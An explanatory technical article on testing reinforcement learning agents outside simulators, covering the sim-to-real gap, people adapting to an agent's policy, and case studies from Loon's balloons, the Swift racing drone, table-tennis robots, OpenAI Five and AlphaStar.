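# Testing reinforcement learning agents outside simulators and with real people

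## What a simulator can and cannot show about an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Most agents learn in a simulator, a computer model of the road, workshop, game or conversation in which they will later act. Before anyone relies on an agent, somebody has to check that what it learned in the simulator still works outside it. Engineers have good methods for checking this when the agent deals only with physical objects and the weather. An agent that drives, plays, negotiates or talks among people is harder to check, because people respond to it and may respond differently once they are familiar with it.

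### The learning loop

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its surroundings, picks an action $a_t$ and receives a number, the reward $r_t$. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected sum of rewards,

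$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Loon, a Google sister company that supplied internet access from balloons in the stratosphere, had a control problem that fits this scheme. Its balloons could not propel themselves sideways. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a task in which the agent has three actions (go up, go down, stay at this height) and steers by finding an altitude where the wind blows the right way. The score is the share of time the balloon spends within 50 km of a fixed ground station.

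Learning by trial and error takes many trials, which can be slow, dangerous and expensive to run in the real world. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Loon's agent learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. A single real balloon would need more than a thousand years to log ten million. Even for an Atari game, a standard amount of training is 200 million frames, which would take over 38 days at the normal 60 frames a second, according to Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They also warn that an agent experimenting with a power grid's breakers, without knowing how slowly they switch, could cause a short circuit and a fire. Equipment and staff add to the cost of real-world training. Some teams do train on real machines, and Zhou and colleagues cite one that trained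 an agent to grasp objects using 580,000 attempts by seven robots, but few laboratories can afford that many robots.

### Where the gap comes from

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as

$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi),$$

the simulated score minus the real score, with the same measure $\psi$ on both sides. This is a fact about one policy. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate it from the difference between the two environments themselves, and the separation is useful. A crude simulator may cost a cautious policy nothing, while a policy that has found one flaw in an excellent simulator, and built its whole strategy on it, can lose everything on the first real run.

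Da and colleagues trace the gap to the four elements of the loop. Observations come first. A simulator can hand the agent the exact state, whereas a camera gives a partial and noisy view. Engineers often add random noise of fixed size to make up for this, but the errors of a real depth camera grow with distance and cluster at the edges of objects. Zhou and colleagues built a rig, for under $400 plus two computers, in which an agent watches an Atari game through a camera and plays it through a hardware-emulated keyboard. The agent from the simulator lost 1160% relative to human-level performance. (A loss can exceed 100% on this scale because the unit is the human result, not the agent's own.)

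The rig also affects the agent's actions, since a key press takes time to arrive. The problem is worse on robots, where motors lag behind their commands, the manufacturer's firmware may filter those commands in undisclosed ways, and a drop in battery voltage reduces the force a motor can deliver.

Transitions differ when the same action in the same state has a different result in the real world than in the simulator, as when the floor is more slippery than modeled or a supposedly rigid arm bends. For example, the open simulator that researchers now use for Loon's task leaves acceleration out of vertical motion. It generates winds with a neural network trained on historical weather data and adds artificial noise in place of real forecast errors.

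A simulated reward can mislead when it depends on information that is unavailable outside the simulator, such as the exact moment of every collision, or when it leaves out something the agent's owner has to pay for.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four headings to agents built on language models, which observe users' messages and act by calling other programs. In one set of tests it cites, the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5% for requests in English to 28.5% for requests in Chinese. Models in these tests often understood the request and chose the right program, but filled in a field in Chinese where the program accepted only English.

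Engineers have several ways to shrink the gap between the simulator and the real world. In system identification, they measure the real system's properties, such as friction, masses and delays, and set the simulator to match. Domain randomisation allows for errors in those measurements by training the policy in many simulators with varied physics or appearance, so that the real world looks like one more variant. If $\xi$ stands for one draw of all those settings, training maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[J_\xi(\pi)]$, the average score over the draws. Da and colleagues note that heavy randomisation can prevent training from converging, so some teams widen the ranges gradually as the policy improves.

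Engineers can fine-tune a policy on data from the real system, often in rounds, using logs from each deployed policy to train the next. A related method corrects the simulator instead. Engineers train a second network to predict the difference between simulated and measured outcomes, add that correction to the simulator, and train the policy again.

### Nine challenges, and which of them remain

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed what separates research settings from working systems. Their nine challenges are:

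1. The agent must often learn from fixed logs that an older controller left behind.
2. Real data are scarce, and every exploratory action has a price.
3. The range of states and actions is very large, as in a recommender system with a huge catalogue.
4. Safety limits must hold during learning too, yet violations hardly ever appear in the logs.
5. Much stays out of view, from wear in a joint to the mental state of a user, and the system drifts over time.
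6. Owners rarely know exactly what they want to optimise, and they care about the worst-served user as well as the average one.
7. Operators want to understand the policy, above all after a failure.
8. The policy must answer at the system's own pace, sometimes within milliseconds.
9. Sensors, motors and rewards come with delays; the value of a recommendation may take weeks to show.

A follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), put eight of the nine challenges, all but explainability, into a simulated test suite. Two of the strongest algorithms of the time failed quickly when several challenges occurred together, as they nearly always do in real systems, even when the challenges were mild.

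More recent benchmarks show mixed results. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) modelled six practical tasks, including controlling a dam, an elevator and a battery in a small power grid. Standard algorithms beat simple hand-written rules on these three, but the learned battery policy's profit varied widely between test episodes, which would matter to an owner. Scarce data is still a problem. When Zhou and colleagues trained an agent directly on their camera rig, it reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps. Imperfect observation and delay also seem to hurt performance, since their simulator-trained agent's performance collapsed on the rig, but the rig introduces both at once and the headline figure does not separate their effects. For language-model agents, Liu and colleagues report that the worst losses come from the sixth challenge, when the agent must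 weigh fees and waiting time as well as the correctness of its answer.

*Gym4ReaL* is itself a set of simulators. Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron complained in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (2021) that most research on real-world challenges stays in simulation and leaves real-world testing for later. Four years later, this is still true of much of the field.

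### When the surroundings include people

In the nine challenges people are mostly operators who want explanations or users whose thoughts the agent cannot observe. They deserve a term of their own in the equation. Let $h_t$ be what the person does at step $t$. Then

$$s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,h_t),\qquad h_t\sim H(\cdot\mid s_t,m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is what the person remembers, or has heard, about the agent. The first half is harmless; it adds one more influence on the next state. The trouble sits in $m_t$. Memories of the agent are memories of its past actions, and the policy produced those actions, so in the long run $H$ depends on $\pi$. Averaging over what people might do gives the transitions that the agent actually faces:

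$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_h H_\pi(h\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,h).$$

The difficulty is that $P$ changes with the policy, as the subscript on the left indicates. In the ordinary loop, $P$ is a fixed property of the world, and a better policy is one that earns more reward under it.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a busy hospital lobby. One version always gives way to pedestrians, and another gives way about half the time. If each version rolls forward from the same spot at the same speed, people who have learned that the first always stops will keep walking into its path, while people used to the second will wait. The state and the action are identical, but the outcomes differ because of how each version behaved in the past.

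People change their behaviour in response to a robot's policy, which weakens all the remedies above. System identification on pedestrians describes only how they behave around the policy in use at the time. Domain randomisation needs a range to draw from, and nobody has measured how people will respond to a policy that does not exist yet. Fine-tuning on real encounters is slow, and it cannot be restarted with the same people, because they have already met the robot. Physical parts also react to a policy in a sense, since rough driving wears out a gearbox sooner, but an engineer can measure the laws governing that wear once and reuse them.

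According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated humans typically follow preset patterns of motion with a few basic reactions to the robot, and a policy can learn to exploit inaccuracies in their behavior. Real people also follow conventions (one of several equally good ways to coordinate, such as passing on the right) that the agent may never have encountered in training.

Loon is a much easier case because a balloon drifts with the wind and, as Garau-Luis and colleagues observe, its actions do not alter the wind. In the notation above, the wind at the next step depends on the weather, not on $a_t$ or $\pi$. An engineer can therefore test a new controller in simulation on the recorded winds of any past week and get a fair estimate of what would have happened, up to the accuracy of the wind data. Replaying recorded pedestrians would give a wrong answer as soon as the robot did something that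 the recorded people had not seen.

The flights supported this. In July 2019, according to Candido, Loon flew one balloon over Peru under the learned controller and another nearby under StationSeeker, the system its engineers had tuned over many years. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. Because two balloons are weak evidence, the team then ran a 39-day test, with nearly 3,000 flight hours, over the Pacific at a site where StationSeeker was known to do very well. The learned controller stayed in range more often and used less power, and Loon moved it into normal service. Candido was not a neutral judge, since he was Loon's chief technology officer, but he had also helped build StationSeeker.

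Loon closed in 2021, but its controller is still used as a benchmark. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) beat it by 24%, though only in the open simulator. Their method plans ahead using forecast winds and requires more computing during the flight. The gain amounts to 1.8 hours a day, which implies that Loon's controller managed about 7.5 hours a day in the simulator, or 31% of the time. For the real flights, *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an average of roughly 55%. Subtracting the real figure from the simulated one would give a sim-to-real gap of minus 24 points, which would be meaningless because the simulated and real flights took place in different winds. Calculating $G$ requires the same task and the same measure in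 both settings.

### Splitting the gap

With people in the loop, a single number for $G$ hides what an engineer most needs to know: whether to work on the physics or on the people. The remedy is to swap the simulated parts for real ones one at a time. Write $J_{ps}$ for the score with real physics and simulated people, and so on, with $p$ for real physics, $h$ for real people and $s$ for the simulated version of either. Then

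$$G=\underbrace{(J_{ss}-J_{ps})}_{\text{physical part}}+\underbrace{(J_{ps}-J_{ph})}_{\text{human part}}.$$

The following invented numbers give the share of deliveries that the lobby robot completes on time. In the test with real physics and simulated people, the real robot moves among motorised dummies that move like the simulator's pedestrians. In the test with simulated physics and real people, volunteers wear virtual-reality headsets.

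| Invented figures | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated physics | 95% | 80% |
| Real physics | 88% | 70% |

The total gap is 95 − 70 = 25 points. Replacing the physics first accounts for 7 points, and then replacing the people accounts for the other 18. A better friction model would therefore address only the smaller part of the gap.

This split depends on the order of replacement. Replacing the people first would give a human part of 15 points instead of 18, and a physical part of 10. The 3-point difference depends on the robot and the people together. Perhaps the real robot brakes with a jolt, which unsettles people but doesn't affect dummies. Anyone who publishes such a split should therefore state the order. With 200 deliveries in each real-world cell, the human part of 18 points has a margin of error of about 8 points either way at 95% confidence, so the 3-point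 difference can't be distinguished from noise. Even that margin is too narrow if the same twenty nurses accounted for all 200 deliveries.

The human part can also change over time. Suppose the 70% was measured in the first week, and after three months, once the staff have learned that the robot always gives way, it completes only 62%. The human part has grown from 18 points to 26, even though the robot hasn't changed. If the engineers now retrain the robot to be more assertive, the staff will adjust again, and the 26 points will have been measured on a policy that is no longer in use.

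### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from tests with human proxies, which are models or recordings that stand in for people, such as a scripted pedestrian, a network that imitates recorded players, or a language model playing a customer. These tests can run millions of times under identical conditions, so they are good for comparing versions of an agent and catching blunders. However, they fill only the left-hand column of the table. A high score may mean that the policy copes well with people or that it exploits a weakness in the proxy, and running more tests against the same proxy will not reveal which.

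Small studies with recruited people can show things about an agent that a simulator cannot. The experimenter can randomly assign people to agents, which makes the cause of a difference in results clear. But these studies are short and have few participants. A volunteer who spends an hour with an agent has barely begun to adapt to it, and may have nothing at stake. Small studies can also miss rare failures. If thirty people take part and nothing goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be about one in ten.

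Anyone may take part in an open trial. Thousands of people can join, and some will try to defeat the agent and share tips on how to do it. This makes open trials the best place to find exploits, which are strategies that beat a particular agent by steering it into situations it handles badly. However, researchers can't control who takes part. Participants are keener and often more skilled than the average person, so an average score from an open trial may not apply to other people.

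Continuous deployment, in which the agent does its job every day, is the only one of the four that lets habits form fully and rare events happen at their natural rate. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the operator keeps changing the policy while the public keeps adjusting to it. Without a comparison group, such as the one Loon held back over the Pacific, nobody can say what would have happened otherwise. The operator also usually owns the data. Candido writes that the move into service improved performance in almost every respect, but gives no figures for that period. Garau-Luis and colleagues found that the great majority of research papers don't cover the time after deployment at all, and they left open which measurements would show that a deployed agent had started to get worse.

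## Racing drones and table-tennis robots against human players

Robots trained in simulation have beaten very good human players at two fast sports, drone racing and table tennis. In both sports, engineers had to measure and correct their simulators' errors. An opponent can change the robot's task more in table tennis than in drone racing. A table-tennis player chooses the placement, speed and spin of each shot, whereas a rival pilot flies the same course a few metres away.

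### How Swift learned to race

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates at more than 100 km/h, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions.

Swift estimates its position from a camera and motion sensors, with the help of a network that finds the corners of the gates in each image. The policy is a second, small network. It receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its own previous command. Its output is the total thrust and the rate of turn about each of three axes. The team trained it in simulation with the reward

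$$r_t=r_t^{\text{prog}}+r_t^{\text{perc}}+r_t^{\text{cmd}}-r_t^{\text{crash}}.$$

The first three terms reward progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view, and smooth commands. The last penalizes hitting a gate or leaving the permitted space. Training took 100 million simulated steps and 50 minutes on one workstation.

On a real drone, fast flight blurs the camera image, so the position estimate drifts, and the air pushes the drone in ways that the simulator's equations miss. The team therefore fitted models of these errors to real flights. They flew the first policy on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while an external motion-capture system supplied the drone's exact position and the drone's own sensors recorded data. They measured the perception error by comparing the sensors' estimates with the true positions, and the physics error by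 comparing the simulator's predicted accelerations with the measured ones.

The perception error had a large random component, so the team modelled it with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that produces many plausible error curves, so that each simulated flight could use a different one. The physics error was largely repeatable, so the team looked up the five most similar moments in the recorded flights and added their average error to the simulated acceleration. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of flights and corrections changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

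Swift's training did not randomise the drone's physics. Kaufmann and colleagues compared their method with domain randomisation in simulated tests, and the randomised policy could not finish a lap once the test included realistic noise or aerodynamics. They concede that this comparison was unfair because only Swift's method had real flight data. When the competing methods were given the same model of the perception noise, they got further round the track, but only Swift's method completed it reliably.

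Fifty seconds of data were enough because very little could change between those flights and the races. The gates stayed in place and the drone was the same. Lighting also mattered, since Swift's perception system can fail if the track looks different than it did in training.

### The races, and what Swift knew of its rival

An outside professional pilot designed the track, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the human pilots had a week to practise. The first drone to complete three laps won. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper.

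Swift won 15 of its 25 races against human pilots, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%, so the results do not establish that Swift would win more than half of a longer series. The evidence that Swift was faster is stronger. It flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time, and over hundreds of timed laps it was quicker on average and more consistent than the pilots. Some of this advantage came from faster reactions. Swift needed about 40 milliseconds to turn sensor readings into a command, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. However, the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

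None of the 31 inputs to Swift's policy describes the other drone, and the reward does not depend on it. The crash penalty covers only gates and boundaries. Human pilots who have a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift flew for the fastest expected time regardless of its position in the race. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it may therefore have taken too much risk when ahead and too little when behind.

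Of Swift's ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from being slower. The four collisions with the opponent are the clearest sign that the gap described in the previous section has a human part. The gate crashes probably belong to the physical part, although turbulence from a rival's drone could have contributed, since Vanover reported feeling turbulence when he flew close behind Swift. A pilot who knew that Swift could not see him might also have blocked its path on purpose, at the risk of losing his own drone, but the collision count does not show whether anyone tried.

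Swift had the advantage of familiar conditions. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, by contrast, the organisers supplied the drone and the track, as heise online's *Autonomous drone beats human drone world champion in race* notes. A drone from Delft University of Technology beat 13 other AI teams there, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*, and then won a knockout tournament against human pilots, including three former champions of the Drone Champions League. It had only one camera, facing forward, which the team's own account, MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, describes as a major difference from earlier autonomous races. A knockout has few races, so the result is weak evidence of the drone's win rate, but it shows that an autonomous drone could beat champions on a course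 its makers had not chosen.

### When the opponent chooses the task

D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, describe Swift's contest as a "head-to-head time trial" and contrast it with their own sport, in which the robot must keep responding to what a person does. The contrast can be written down. Let $b$ be an incoming ball, with its position, velocity and spin, and let $R_\pi(b)$ be the probability that a robot with policy $\pi$ returns it. The robot's overall return rate is

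$$J(\pi)=\sum_b D_\pi(b)\,R_\pi(b),$$

where $D_\pi(b)$ is the share of balls of type $b$ that opponents hit when they face this robot. Better physics improves the estimate of $R_\pi$. Only people can supply $D_\pi$, and they change it as they learn what the robot finds difficult.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot returns 80% of balls with topspin (forward rotation) and 20% of balls with heavy underspin (backward rotation). If one ball in ten has underspin, the robot returns 74% overall. An opponent who notices the weakness and plays underspin half the time lowers that to 50%, although neither the robot nor the physics has changed. In drone racing, a human pilot cannot exploit an autonomous drone's weaknesses by changing the course in a comparable way, because the gates are fixed.

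D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a table-tennis robot from an industrial arm on rails. Its software has 17 low-level skills, each a small network. Thirteen are for rallies and four are for returning serves. Some are general-purpose, while others aim to one side or hit fast. The team trained them with an evolutionary method because it gave smoother movements than the usual reinforcement learning algorithms. This method tries random changes to a network's weights and moves towards the ones that score better.

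A high-level controller picks one skill each time the opponent hits the ball. It first chooses forehand or backhand. For a serve, it also estimates the spin and picks a matching skill. For a rally ball, it looks up how well each skill has returned similar balls, and hand-written rules use that record to draw up a shortlist. One rule favours fast returns, and another aims at the opponent's weaker side. The controller then chooses skill $i$ from the shortlist with probability

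$$p_i=\frac{e^{H_i+R_i}}{\sum_j e^{H_j+R_j}},$$

where $R_i$ is the skill's recorded return rate for such balls and $H_i$ is a running preference. The preference tends to rise when the skill's return lands and to fall when it fails. It starts from the same value for every new opponent and carries over from game to game, so the robot gradually shifts away from skills that this particular person can defeat.

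### The cycle of play and retraining

An earlier DeepMind project needed six hours of real-world practice to tune a robot to rally with one person. D'Ambrosio and colleagues wanted a robot that could play against anyone, so they trained its skills entirely in simulation and used human players to determine which balls to simulate.

The team began by recording 40 minutes of play between humans, plus 480 balls from a throwing machine. For each ball, they worked out the starting position, velocity and spin that would reproduce its flight in the simulator. This gave about 2,600 balls for training the robot's first skills. The robot then played people, and the team recorded their shots, added them to the collection and retrained the robot. The team ran this cycle seven times for rallies and twice for serves, over three months and with more than 50 opponents. By the end, the collection held 14,200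 rally balls and 3,400 serves. The robot was still improving after the seventh cycle.

Using whole recorded shots was better than the earlier practice of drawing speed, height and direction independently from measured ranges, which wastes training on combinations that no amateur would play. The team also made the simulator pick more shots of the types that the robot was returning badly.

This approach works because each training episode covers only one ball. The opponent cannot affect the ball's flight after hitting it, so replaying a recorded ball is as valid as replaying the recorded winds in Loon's balloon simulator. The opponent's next ball, however, depends on the robot's return. The training could therefore teach the robot to return balls but not to build up a point over several shots, which D'Ambrosio and colleagues list as a limitation.

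### Results by level, and the weaknesses players found

For the final study, a professional coach rated the skill of 59 volunteers. Twenty-nine of them, none of whom had faced the robot before, each played a three-game match against it. The robot won 13 of the 29 matches. The coach was a co-author and also refereed the matches, but the ratings agreed with the volunteers' own accounts of their playing experience.

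| Opponents | Matches won by the robot | Points won by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced and above | 0% | 34% |

The matches used rules adapted for the robot, which could not serve. The human always served, and neither side could score directly from the serve. In a smaller trial of five matches, people could win or lose points on their own serves, and the robot won only one match, against a beginner. The amateur level that D'Ambrosio and colleagues claim for the robot therefore applies to rallies. They rate its serve returns at about beginner level.

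The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player. It did worse in the second game and recovered somewhat in the third. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that people needed a game to get used to a loud machine and an unfamiliar paddle, that the better players then found the robot's weak points, and that the robot adapted in turn. Three games are too few to confirm this, but a one-game test would have been misleading.

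The team knew of four weaknesses before the study: heavy underspin, very fast balls, very low balls, and balls that landed close to the net. Skilled players discovered the underspin weakness for themselves in the second and third games. The robot's return rate fell to 50% with moderate underspin and reached zero soon after, partly because a safety rule kept the paddle from getting too close to the table, where underspin balls tend to stay. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments were significantly more likely to have won, but they were also better players in general, so it is impossible to tell from the comments alone how many matches were won because of the discovery. Some intermediate players spotted the weakness but lacked the technique to exploit it.

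People in the study served a different mix of balls from the one in the training data. Underspin serves made up 5% of the training collection, but the controller selected an underspin skill for 18% of serves in the study. The true share was probably higher, because in earlier tests the spin detector had missed 60% of underspin serves and raised no false alarms.

In rallies, too, performance shifted. The robot's most-used skill, a fast backhand, landed 70% of its returns in simulation and 41% in the study. D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute such drops to both the simulator's physics and the harder shots people hit when they wanted to win. Simulating the shots from the study would separate the two causes. If the skill landed, say, 50% of them in simulation, 20 of the 29 percentage points lost would come from the difference in shots and 9 from the physics.

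### Sony's Ace and the professionals

The strongest table-tennis robot with published results is Sony's Ace. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that Ace's arm has eight joints and that its total delay is about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite players. Nine ordinary cameras track the ball's position, and three special sensors measure its spin, which DeepMind's robot could not read well. In the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026), Michael Spranger, who heads Sony AI, says the team kept the robot's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's. He says a robot that won just by hitting the ball too fast for anyone to return would not be playing the game.

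Ace also plays under official rules, and it serves. It played its first formal matches in April 2025, with licensed umpires. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* gives the results by individual game: it won 7 of 13 against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals. In December it won one of two matches against professionals.

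Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace played nine sessions against eight players with current or recent world rankings, and beat seven of them at least once. The seven included Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's rankings, and Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic team silver medals. Sony ran five of the nine sessions internally, without outside umpires, but the sessions against Kihara and Hirano were not among these.

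Ace won at least three-quarters of its matches in every session against women. Against the four men, it won all of its matches in one session, half in another, a third in another and none in the remaining one. Hirano guessed that Ace might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The guess for men looks generous, since the three men who won at least half of their matches against Ace had career-best rankings of 99th, 211th and 296th.

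Sony improved Ace through much the same cycle that DeepMind had used, retraining it on shots from the 2025 matches and from later internal matches with professionals. Sony AI explains that the robot has to face stronger players to collect data on how they play. As opponents smashed harder, the team also found that its simulator overestimated air drag on very fast balls, so returns that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. Weaker opponents hardly ever hit the ball hard enough for the error to matter, so the simulator would have seemed accurate in tests against them. In this case, the physical and human parts of the gap are hard to separate because the size of the physics error depends on who is playing.

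Other changes made Ace harder to predict. One network now performs nine skills, one for each combination of three directions and three kinds of spin, and the robot varies them during a match. Hirano said she could not play the usual mind games with it, and that she could not tell where the ball would go because Ace stops before it hits.

The players in Sony's results had never faced Ace before their first sessions, and only Shiomi had a second. Human opponents at this level can study each other's matches and meet repeatedly. Shiomi, once ranked 32nd among women, lost three-quarters of her matches in February and all of them three weeks later. Her results don't suggest that she was learning to beat the robot, but both sessions were internal, and Sony was still improving Ace during those months. A better test would freeze the policy and give a few professionals several weeks to practise against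 it. Swift's human rivals had a week to practise on the track, but practice could not have let them change the course that Swift had to fly.

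## Dota 2, StarCraft II and Go agents against the public

An agent that plays Go or a video game trains in the same game it will later play, so it avoids most of the simulator errors that a table-tennis robot has to cope with, such as slightly wrong air drag and spin. Nearly all of its sim-to-real gap comes from people, who may play in ways that its training partners never did. In self-play, those partners are current or past copies of the agent. Game theory gives a reason to expect this seemingly narrow preparation to work in two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

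### What an equilibrium guarantees

Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average payoff to a player who uses policy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses $\sigma$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game that treats both sides alike, an equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$u(\pi^*,\sigma)\ge 0\quad\text{for every }\sigma,$$

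so it cannot lose on average to anyone. The inequality covers opponents who have studied the policy for years. What people remember about the agent, the $m_t$ that caused so much trouble for the lobby robot, does no harm here.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium is to throw each shape a third of the time. Whatever the opponent does, a third of the games are wins, a third losses and a third draws. Now take a policy that throws rock half the time and the other two shapes a quarter each. An opponent who always throws paper wins 50% of the games, loses 25% and gains 0.25 points per game. This is the policy's exploitability, which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond the value of the game. Here the value is zero, so

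$$E(\pi)=\max_\sigma u(\sigma,\pi).$$

An equilibrium policy has $E=0$, but it misses easy gains. Suppose 80% of the public always throws scissors, 10% rock and 10% paper. The rock-heavy policy earns 0.25 against scissors, nothing against rock and −0.25 against paper, for an average of 0.175 points per game. The equilibrium policy earns zero, so a public test would rank the exploitable policy higher. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents.

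Self-play is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent favours rock, its next copy learns to favour paper, the one after that learns to favour scissors, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. One remedy is to train against a uniform mixture of all past versions. In theory, that mixture converges to an equilibrium if each new version is a best response to the versions before it.

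In a large game, a neural network only approximates a best response. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, and training covers a tiny fraction of them. That fraction is also biased, because both players in self-play evaluate positions the same way. If the network gives a formation a low value, neither copy builds it, so few games can correct the value if it is wrong. An opponent who plays differently can steer the game into that formation.

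Nobody can compute the exploitability $E$ exactly for a game of this size. *NashPG* (2025) does so for two miniature versions of poker. For larger games, it freezes the policy and trains a new opponent to beat it. This opponent's score against the policy gives a lower bound on $E$.

The guarantee also holds only when exactly two sides have opposed interests, so it does not apply to games with more sides, such as Diplomacy, or to cooperative tasks, such as those in Overcooked.

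### OpenAI Five and the Arena

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players fight over a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Teammates win or lose together, so each team can count as one player in the two-player theory.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five copies of one network. It trained for ten months, playing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. The researchers randomly varied the heroes and their items, a form of domain randomisation. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0.

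Two games against one team give little evidence of how an agent would handle tactics that other people might try. An earlier OpenAI bot for one-against-one matches had been vulnerable to clever strategies, and OpenAI invited the public to find out whether OpenAI Five was too. During the Arena event, from 18 to 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against it, and it won 99.4% of them. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, reasoning that people often quit when they are losing. Excluding those games barely changes the win rate, which becomes 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117).

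The OpenAI Five Arena tested only a small part of Dota 2, one that the agent had practised intensively. Players could choose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117, which reduced the number of ways to fill the two teams from about 22 quadrillion to about 4.9 million. Four items that let a player control several units at once were unavailable. Hand-written scripts also decided the order in which OpenAI Five bought items.

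Only 29 teams beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, winning 42 games between them. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat. ONE Esports reports that Alpha Red, a Thai professional team, won it in a 45-minute game that drew allegations of cheating. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that a single team won ten of the 42 games and that only three others won three in a row.

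The team with ten wins won them in a row, and ONE Esports attributes the streak to consistent split-pushing, a tactic in which players spread out and attack buildings in several places instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight. OpenAI Five was strongest in big fights. Berner and colleagues write that it relied heavily on them, and that early versions fell behind when opponents avoided fighting. The tactic may have exploited what remained of that weakness, or these players may simply have been very good. Having several ordinary teams copy the tactic would have separated the two explanations.

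The average team played 2.3 games, so most had no chance to look for a weakness in the agent. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. That rate overstates their skill because it excludes equally good teams that happened to win no games, but it is forty times the public's overall rate of 0.6%.

Games against another agent gave better evidence of how far OpenAI Five was from an equilibrium. After the Arena, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game, with about 20% of the compute that OpenAI Five had used. Rerun beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games, whereas an equilibrium policy would have lost no more than half. Rerun may have been stronger overall, so its wins don't necessarily point to a particular weakness in OpenAI Five. They do show that much better play was possible, even though almost nobody in the public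 could beat OpenAI Five.

### AlphaStar on the public ladder

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a game in which two players build bases and armies and command hundreds of units in real time. Each player picks one of three races, which have different units and buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues expected plain self-play to keep cycling through the same strategies, because many of them beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors. They also doubted that trial and error would discover good strategies from scratch. A player who has mastered ground units will lose more games by building a few aircraft badly, so training discourages the experiment.

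They dealt with the second problem by using recorded human games. The network first learned to imitate the players in 971,000 games, which by itself put it above 84% of ranked players. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty kept the policy close to this imitation, a technique known as human regularisation.

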